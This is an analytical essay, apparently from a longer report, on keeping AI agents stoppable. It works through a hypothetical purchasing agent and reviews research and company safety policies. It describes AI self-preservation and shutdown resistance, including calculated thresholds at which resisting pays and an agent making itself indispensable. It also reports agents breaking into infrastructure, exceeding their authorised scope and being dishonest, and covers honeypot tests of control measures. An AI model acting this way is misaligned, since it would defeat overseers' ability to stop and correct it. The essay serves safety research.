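Both incidents are poor guides to how a purchasing agent would behave. The agents were attempting difficult hacking tasks with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its public products could cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The incidents also didn't begin with agents refusing to stop, so they provide little evidence about q, but they are much better evidence about p. A company that estimates p from a diagram of what its agent can reach may get it wrong, because the diagram may be out of date or may never have been accurate.

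Tighter security would narrow this gap. But researchers told Axios that better security controls alone wouldn't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### When stopping costs too much

Dependence can prevent an interruption even when the company's limits have no gaps. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation can keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet find it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. The agent needs no special skill or wish to survive, and p may be zero, because the organisation never gives the order to interrupt it.

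Suppose a manager suspects that the purchasing agent is doing something seriously wrong. If she is right, leaving it running will cost the company $200,000. Stopping it costs a fixed amount, C, whether she is right or not. If s is the chance that she is right, she should stop the agent when:

s × $200,000 > C

In the first month, the staff still know how to do the purchasing and a stop costs $2,000, so the manager should stop the agent if she is just over 1% sure it is misbehaving. After six months, nobody remembers the reorder schedule, and a stop would halt production and cost $50,000. Now she should wait until she is more than 25% sure, because waiting costs less on average until then. The company has become much more tolerant of possible misbehaviour, but the ceiling on defeated interruptions doesn't reflect this because it excludes orders to stop that are never given.

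In response to the July incident, OpenAI paused training of its latest models intended for deployment and, as of late August, was still holding back its largest planned run, "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". It accepted that cost once it knew that its agents had broken into another company. Earlier in July, when it had less evidence, it had restarted the tests within days. This fits the inequality, although OpenAI blames the slow response on poor communication between its teams and has published nothing showing that the cost of stopping was the reason.

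A well-behaved agent creates dependence by being good at its job. Shah and colleagues raise a more troubling possibility, that an agent that intends to do something unsafe later has an incentive to make itself indispensable first, so that stopping it would cause harm. The purchasing agent could do this by cutting warehouse stock to two days' supply and arranging forty small deliveries a day. Managers might well praise the change because it would save money on storage, but no clerk could run the resulting system.

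Stopping an agent safely may therefore require more than cutting off its access. In an example from Shah and colleagues, taking control away from an AI driver heading for a wall doesn't help unless something else steers the car. They suggest falling back on a less capable but more trusted system, but note that it may be unable to manage the stronger agent's work or even wind it down safely. The company could avoid some of this problem by restricting the agent's strategy as well as its access. For example, requiring every warehouse to hold ten days' supply would raise storage costs but give staff ten days to take over.

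### Practising without the agent

As a remedy, Shah and colleagues propose regular drills in which the fallback takes over. For one day each month, the purchasing staff might work from a spreadsheet and a list of phone numbers. This would keep them in practice and expose problems, such as a supplier's ordering site for which only the agent has the password.

If drills reduced the cost of a real stop from $50,000 to $10,000, the manager could again act on a suspicion of just over 5%. Six monthly drills at $1,500 each would cost $9,000. That is worth paying if she seriously doubts the agent even once in those six months, though a company that has never had such doubts might consider the money wasted.

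*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that people count as a fallback only if the organisation has staffed the role, the staff can still do the work without the AI, and they practise often enough to keep that ability. It calls a fallback "fictional" if the organisation has not maintained the old manual process, even if the fallback appears in official records. Where no fallback is possible, it recommends planning how to stop using the system and designing the software so that the organisation can switch to another provider's model.

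According to *The Law of Stop*, existing rules on emergency operations and recovery don't require an organisation to be able to deliver its service without AI. The EU AI Act says only that backup plans "may" be part of making a system robust. The article proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to keep essential services going while an AI system is stopped. It also proposes that the authority that can order a stop should have its own plan for acting without the systems it might have to shut down. This is sensible, because a regulator that uses the same model as the banks it supervises would face the manager's dilemma itself.

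Drills have limits. Shah and colleagues warn that a powerful agent could predict what the fallback will do and make it serve the agent's goal. If the clerks always order from the approved supplier list, an agent that can edit the list can influence what they buy. A one-day drill also can't reveal problems that take three weeks to appear, such as a missed contract renewal. And an agent that expects to be back at work the next morning has little reason to resist the drill, so its cooperation is weak evidence of how it would respond to permanent replacement.

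### Whether companies will pay

Developers and their customers have strong reasons to loosen these limits. Agents are valuable because they can choose how to do a job. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* observes that this tempts developers to give them a wide range of tools and credentials from the start. Shah and colleagues expect that users may want to grant more autonomy as agents become more reliable, since being asked for decisions is tiring. Many of these checks are needed now anyway because agents make mistakes. As mistakes become rarer, safety may be the main reason left for keeping the checks.

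Shah and colleagues nevertheless think that limiting agents to well-defined tasks and a fixed set of resources, which they call bounded autonomy, would sacrifice fairly little. Inventing a cure for a disease takes deep expertise but rarely full autonomy. An AI agent can also be much more specialised than a person. A coding agent could perhaps manage with permission to read the internet and write to a short list of sites, while a human engineer does too many different things to work that way. Shah and colleagues don't measure how much would be lost, and a company selling a general-purpose assistant would probably dispute their view.

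The evidence on the staff time required is mixed but not discouraging. Suppose the purchasing agent handles 100 tasks a day and lacks a needed permission for 21 of them, as in Noyan's test. If each request takes a manager five minutes, the manager spends an hour and three quarters a day on them. A company that once paid several clerks to do the purchasing can afford that. At Haiku's rate of 11 requests, the manager would spend 55 minutes, but the agent's permissions would be somewhat looser.

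The bigger danger is that after a month of these requests, the manager may start approving them without reading them because almost all have been legitimate, or make the permissions permanent to stop the interruptions. So a limit that wrongly refuses too much will lead users to grant the exceptions that undo it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore recommends judging such limits by their false refusals and the burden on users, as well as by the attacks they prevent.

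Better-designed limits can sometimes reduce both problems. Noyan estimated that using a fixed list of approved recipients for external email, instead of asking the model to judge each case, reduced the share of tasks that lost a needed permission from 21% to 18% and raised precision from 0.915 to 0.940. An approved list suits purchasing particularly well, because the company already knows most of its suppliers.

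Premise 4 is therefore believable for an agent with narrow, repetitive work if it means that a company could keep the limits in place without too much disruption, but it is much less convincing as a prediction that companies will. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* says that organisations rarely achieve least privilege in practice, and that general-purpose agents make it harder because their tasks vary so much. A manager notices the disruption from a refused request the same afternoon, but she may never learn that an expired login prevented a problem. If she let all of the purchasing agent's exceptions lapse after six months, she would find out within a week or two which ones it needed, though this would probably delay some deliveries and annoy a factory manager.

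## How capacity limits and motives affect each other

A manager who lets the purchasing agent's surplus permissions lapse lowers p, the agent's chance of defeating an order to stop. She may also raise or lower q, the chance that the agent tries. A company that uses both a capacity limit and a motivation fix therefore can't assume that each works as well as it would alone.

### How each strategy can help the other

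A capacity limit can partly substitute for a motivation fix by lowering p, the agent's chance of success, below the threshold at which resisting is worthwhile. This follows from the arithmetic, but the shutdown experiments can't confirm it because they didn't vary the model's chance of success.

Limits can also protect a model's motives during training. If a model raises its score by exploiting a gap in its training environment, the training rewards it for looking for gaps. A better-sealed environment has fewer gaps to exploit, so training is less likely to reward this by accident. In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines that advise developers not to reward such exploits and to adjust the grading to penalise models that attempt them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*.

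In the other direction, an agent that doesn't seek access keeps its own p low. The purchasing agent's 2% weekly chance of getting a spare login added up to 41% over 26 weeks, but if it reports each login within the week, the chance that it holds one at any given time never rises above about 2%. In the experiments in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, training made models less likely to choose broad permissions when narrow ones would do, which suggests that training can produce something like this behavior. But the experiments tested how models choose tools, not how they act when they expect to be shut down.

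### Limits as obstacles

An agent with a goal has a reason to remove anything that slows its work, and capacity limits often slow it. Suppose the purchasing agent loses half a day whenever it needs a customs record, because only a manager can open the customs site. It would do its job better with its own login. It could want one without thinking about shutdown, but p may be higher once it has one.

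Some recent behaviour fits this pattern. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved its planned next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in the blogger Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model would continue a task without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools even when this might be unsafe. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that a different OpenAI model got limited internet access during training by exploiting a configuration error. Neither case shows a model trying to stay switched on. They also don't show that the restrictions made the models' motives worse, because a model with free internet access would have had nothing to get around.

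A limit can also make compliance less attractive. Carlsmith observes that agents often have the strongest incentives to seize power when their cooperative options are most oppressive. He draws this lesson from human societies, not from findings about AI, but the inequality for resistance gives the same result. The agent with much to gain (S = 90, F = 40, I = 10, N = 0) has a threshold of 0.38. Suppose new limits cut its chance of success from 0.5 to 0.3, which should deter it. But its successor will work under the same limits and run the warehouses badly, so the value of complying (N) falls to −20. If successful resistance would also free the agent from the limits, S is still 90. The threshold then falls to 30/130, or 0.23, so the agent still resists with a 0.3 chance of success. The limits have reduced the risk of successful resistance from 50% to 30%, but the company expected them to reduce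 it to zero.

This gives the company a reason to prefer limits that block resistance without interfering with ordinary work. A login that renews smoothly every Friday barely gets in the way of the agent's goal, while a cap that regularly leaves a warehouse empty seriously hinders it.

### What a clean record under limits can show

Suppose the company pauses the purchasing agent 20 times while holding p at 0.05, and the agent complies every time. Before the first pause, the company thought there was a 10% chance that the agent was reckless and would resist at any odds, a 10% chance that it was calculating, with a threshold of 0.38, and an 80% chance that it was well motivated and would never resist.

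A reckless agent would almost certainly have resisted, failed and been caught. A calculating agent would have complied all 20 times, just like a well-motivated one. The record therefore nearly rules out the reckless agent but slightly raises the chance that the agent is calculating, from 10% to 11%. If the company takes the record as proof that it can loosen the limits, and does so until p is 0.6, the chance that the agent defeats the next order rises from almost zero to 6.7%.

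To tell the two remaining possibilities apart, the company has to see what the agent does when resistance looks likely to work. Carlsmith discusses giving AIs fake opportunities to misbehave. The company could leave an administrator's login that appears to work where the agent will find it, and then order a permanent replacement. If the agent uses the login, the company learns something that 20 more pauses under tight limits would not have revealed. If the agent doesn't use it, the agent may have behaved well or may have spotted the trap.

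### Making compliance more attractive

Carlsmith's other form of option control, rewarding cooperation, raises N, the value the agent puts on complying. The reward has to close the gap between what the agent expects from resisting and what it expects from complying:

chance of payment × reward ≥ p(S + F) − F − I − N

The chance of payment is the agent's own estimate. For the agent with much to gain, the smallest reward that works is:

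| Agent's chance of defeating the order | Agent is sure of payment | Agent thinks payment is 50% likely | Agent thinks payment is 10% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 30 | 150 |
| 0.6 | 28 | 56 | 280 |
| 0.9 | 67 | 134 | 670 |

Limits and rewards work well together here. Cutting the agent's chance of success from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces the necessary reward by more than three quarters. Carlsmith is therefore most hopeful about rewarding weaker AIs. A sufficiently dominant AI could simply take what people would offer it, and other AIs might bid for its help in a joint attempt to seize power.

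The table also shows why credibility matters so much. Carlsmith divides credibility into making the promise true and giving the AI enough evidence that it is true. A company can easily keep a promise about how it will treat an agent next week, but it can't be nearly as sure of keeping one that depends on laws and institutions 30 years from now. Still, the agent only has to think payment is likely enough.

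Carlsmith expects advanced AIs to be good at working out what is true, which should help an honest company. But the company also controls most of what its agent sees, and its tests may be full of fictional emails and fake logins. An agent that has met many of these could reasonably treat a real offer as another test. As Carlsmith understands it, Anthropic once offered to deploy a model, with at least three fifths of its time spent on coding, as thanks for revealing its true goal, and then didn't follow through. He suggests a communication channel that developers use only for sincere offers and never for tricks. The company could then keep testing its agent with fake logins elsewhere.

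The size of the reward needed depends on what the agent wants. A small reward is enough for an agent that mainly cares about finishing this month's stocktake, or is satisfied with a modest amount of computing time. An agent that always wants more resources over the very long term may ask for more than people would sensibly give, and Carlsmith thinks this could be a serious barrier. Such motives also most naturally lead an AI to seek power.

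A company that can't read its agent's motives may not know what reward to offer it. Carlsmith's suggestions include offering general-purpose goods, such as limited control over a secure set of computers, or saving a copy of the AI and working out later what it wanted. But control over computers also gives the AI access to computing power, which can raise p if the company doesn't contain it properly. Rewards work best for cooperation that people can verify. For example, an agent that admits to underperforming on a test can prove it by doing the task properly.

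### Anthropic's promise to keep retired models

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of every model it has publicly released, for at least as long as the company exists. It did so partly because some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Carlsmith gives saving weights as an example of something people can do now that makes a later reward more likely.

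The company's promise to save a model's weights only partly rewards compliance, because a model doesn't have to comply to benefit from it. Suppose preservation is worth 20 to the agent with much to gain. If the company saved the agent's weights only after it complied, the agent's threshold would rise from 0.38 to 0.54. Saving them even after a failed attempt to resist still helps, but the threshold rises only to 0.45 because preservation also makes failure less bad.

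But preservation only helps if the agent values it. The purchasing agent might be indifferent, because a model in storage can't keep warehouses stocked. Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence especially when its replacement didn't share its values, and saving the old model doesn't change the new one's values.

Anthropic also interviews models before retiring them and records their preferences, but doesn't promise to act on them. In a pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement. It asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and to support users who had become attached to particular models, and Anthropic took steps on both requests. Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Keeping small promises like these may make later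 offers more credible. Anthropic's announcement doesn't report any test of whether the commitments make models less likely to resist shutdown.

Haggstrom points out in *On model weight preservation* that Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights can conflict with capacity limits. If a model turned out to be extremely dangerous, keeping its weights might be unacceptably reckless, because somebody could steal them or an AI could smuggle them out. Anthropic should then break its promise. A model that foresees this has less reason to rely on the promise, and the models most likely to foresee it are the dangerous ones, whose cooperation matters most. Meditations on Digital Minds' *Model weight preservation* calls the policy a good precedent but a doubtful direct intervention, which seems about right for its effect on shutdown resistance too.

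### When two safeguards fail together

A company with a decent motivation fix and a decent limit may be tempted to multiply their failure rates. This can go badly wrong. Suppose that 10% of the agents it might have are dangerous, with q and p both at 0.8. The other 90% have a q of 0.05 and a p of 0.02. The averages are:

average q = (0.1 × 0.8) + (0.9 × 0.05) = 0.125

average p = (0.1 × 0.8) + (0.9 × 0.02) = 0.098

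Multiplying them gives a risk of about 1.2%. But an agent's willingness to resist has to be combined with its own chance of success, not the average agent's:

risk = (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8) + (0.9 × 0.05 × 0.02) = 0.0649

The true risk is about 6.5%, more than five times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the dangerous 10%. The average of q × p equals the product of their averages plus their covariance, which measures how much q and p rise and fall together. Here the covariance is about 0.053, which is over four fifths of the risk.

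The factors q and p probably rise together. An agent that wants to keep running will look for spare logins, and one that deceives its testers can hide both its motives and its skills. Zvi quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra had become less honest about its own actions and worse at staying within its authorised scope. Dishonesty makes both factors harder to measure, and a model that exceeds its scope can gain more access. A rushed company may also cut corners on training and security at the same time.

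*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether different alignment methods would fail in the same cases. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail only once in 10 billion cases if their failures were independent, but they would be no better than one safeguard if they always failed in the same cases. Dung and Mai compared seven methods with seven conditions that could defeat them, and tentatively concluded that the methods share many of these conditions, though with notable variation.

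They left monitoring and similar controls out of the comparison but thought them promising as extra layers because they work so differently. This difference is a good reason to combine a motivation fix with a capacity limit, even a mediocre one. Suppose the company's fix fails 20% of the time. If the company adds a second training method that fails 10% of the time, and only when the fix also fails, there is a 10% chance that both fail. If it instead adds a limit that fails 30% of the time, independently of the fix, that chance drops to 6%.

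It is uncertain how independent a capacity limit is of training methods, because two of the conditions Dung and Mai describe could defeat both equally easily. One is that developers are unable or unwilling to make the sacrifices that safety requires, and the other is a sudden jump in ability. Dung and Mai illustrate the first with a proposal to build only AI as capable as that of 2010, which would be safe but which many developers would reject as too great a sacrifice. OpenAI promises "safety through redundancy" in its published safety principles, but stacking safeguards achieves this only if something other than their number keeps them from failing together.

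### How to divide the effort

Control advocates such as Shlegeris and Greenblatt rely mainly on capacity limits, at least for the first very powerful AIs. Carlsmith's first recommendation is to pursue both strategies as far as possible, by trying to make an AI that behaves well even when it could easily succeed in going rogue and also restricting it as if its motives were as bad as possible. Rewards for cooperation would be a further safeguard. He acknowledges that resources are limited but doesn't say how to divide them in a particular case.

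He thinks developers will probably need a mature science of shaping motives by the time they build superintelligence, and some success with motives well before then. His reason is that as AIs get stronger, they become harder to restrict and people have less to offer them in a bargain.

Google DeepMind's approach to misalignment, set out by Shah and colleagues in 2025, is to train the model to be aligned and to use monitoring and access controls as a second line of defence in case the training fails. Carlsmith regards this as roughly the layered defence he favours. Dung and Mai note that Shah and colleagues explicitly invoke defence in depth when they discuss misuse by people.

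These positions disagree mainly about how much each strategy can be trusted at a given level of ability, and less about whether to use both. For both control advocates and Carlsmith, the main question is whether AIs working under tight limits can make real progress on alignment. If the AIs' work only looks good, as Wentworth fears, people will reach superintelligence without knowing how to shape its motives, even if the limits hold perfectly.

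### Safety cases that combine the two

In 2024, AISI thought tests of ability were enough to rule out certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, because models of the time weren't capable of causing them. Researchers were already sketching arguments for stronger models. For example, *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) outlined how a developer might argue that a model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by scheming.

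Even a safety argument based on alignment may need a capacity limit. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) relies on a training method in which AIs argue opposing sides of a question. Three of its four main claims are that training has come close to a stable outcome, that mistakes are rare at that point, and that they stay rare when the system is in use. The fourth is that the system can't cause unacceptable outcomes at that error rate. If the purchasing agent takes 500 actions a day and gets one in 10,000 wrong, it makes a mistake about once every 20 days. Whether the company can accept that depends on the most damage a single action can do, which in turn depends on limits such as the spending cap.

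OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express reports that they apply only to frontier reinforcement learning, not to later use of the models.

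In several of the guidelines, one safeguard supports another. Automated graders shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because training on it could teach the model to hide its thoughts from monitors. Developers should track how often models recognise tests and set rates at which development must stop. They should have versions of the model from partway through training attack its containment, and keep records that an agent can't alter. The monitoring system should be able to pause a run automatically as well as alert a person on call.

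Zvi thinks the full list would be far better than current practice but wouldn't make an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He particularly wants developers to treat an intention or attempt to misbehave as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. This would help with the problem of clean records, since a blocked attempt is some of the best evidence a company can get about q. If the company counts only successful escapes, an effective capacity limit will make its agent's motives look better than they are.

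The news that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra came out the same day the company published the guidelines. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the decision part of the normal course of business and said the model wouldn't have been good for users. The company hopes to train later models from the same base. This is evidence that a developer will sometimes hold back a model because of how it behaves, rather than rely on limits to make up for it, but it doesn't show that OpenAI thought the model would resist shutdown.

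By November, OpenAI was describing a different balance for each stage of a model's life. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company relies more on sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and monitoring during training, when alignment is less certain. Frontier training has no live internet access, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break out. As models gain broader access in deployment, alignment and system-level controls become more important. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

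This order makes sense, but it requires confidence in a model's motives to grow as its p rises. Much of the evidence for that confidence comes from an environment designed to make misbehaviour fail, where a model might have behaved well only because it expected misbehaviour to fail. Reviewers therefore have to consider what the model would do with the access it is about to receive.

OpenAI has kept some limits that don't rely on motives. IT之家 reports that a central control can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order. It operates in the infrastructure that runs the models, so individual research projects don't need working stop mechanisms of their own. The 35 seconds start only when the order is given, so the system still depends on quick detection.

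According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research, an outside assessor, will study whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers and, if so, whether existing safeguards would detect it. Asking both questions about the same model is much better for finding correlated failures than having separate teams report averages for motives and security.

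### Evidence that would justify relaxing a limit

OpenAI relaxed a limit in July 2026, when it restored some access to its long-running model. In August, it was using smaller training runs to assess model behaviour and check its safeguards before starting its largest one. In November, it published an essay proposing limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. These limits could change as confidence in alignment grows. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks people could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the models.

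For a smaller decision, the company with the purchasing agent can work out how much evidence it needs. Suppose it will accept a 1% chance that the agent defeats an order. The more a relaxed limit raises p, the lower q has to be:

| p after the change | Highest acceptable q | Trials without any resistance needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20% | 14 |
| 0.3 | 3.3% | 89 |
| 0.9 | 1.1% | 269 |

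A clean record under the old limit doesn't count towards these trials. In each trial, the agent has to believe that resisting shutdown is about as likely to succeed as it would be after the change, and that it has as much to lose by stopping. The trials also have to differ enough that recognising one doesn't help the agent recognise the others. A company would struggle to stage 269 convincing trials of this kind, which is a good reason to be very reluctant to let p rise to 0.9.

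The company also needs to estimate p again, with thorough elicitation and the new access. It should then test motives in the situations where the limits are weakest, such as when the key manager is on holiday.

The company needs less evidence about the agent to make a change it can easily reverse. For example, it can raise the spending cap for two weeks and have the bank restore the old cap automatically. It should want stronger evidence before letting the last clerk who knows the reorder schedule leave, because that is much harder to undo.
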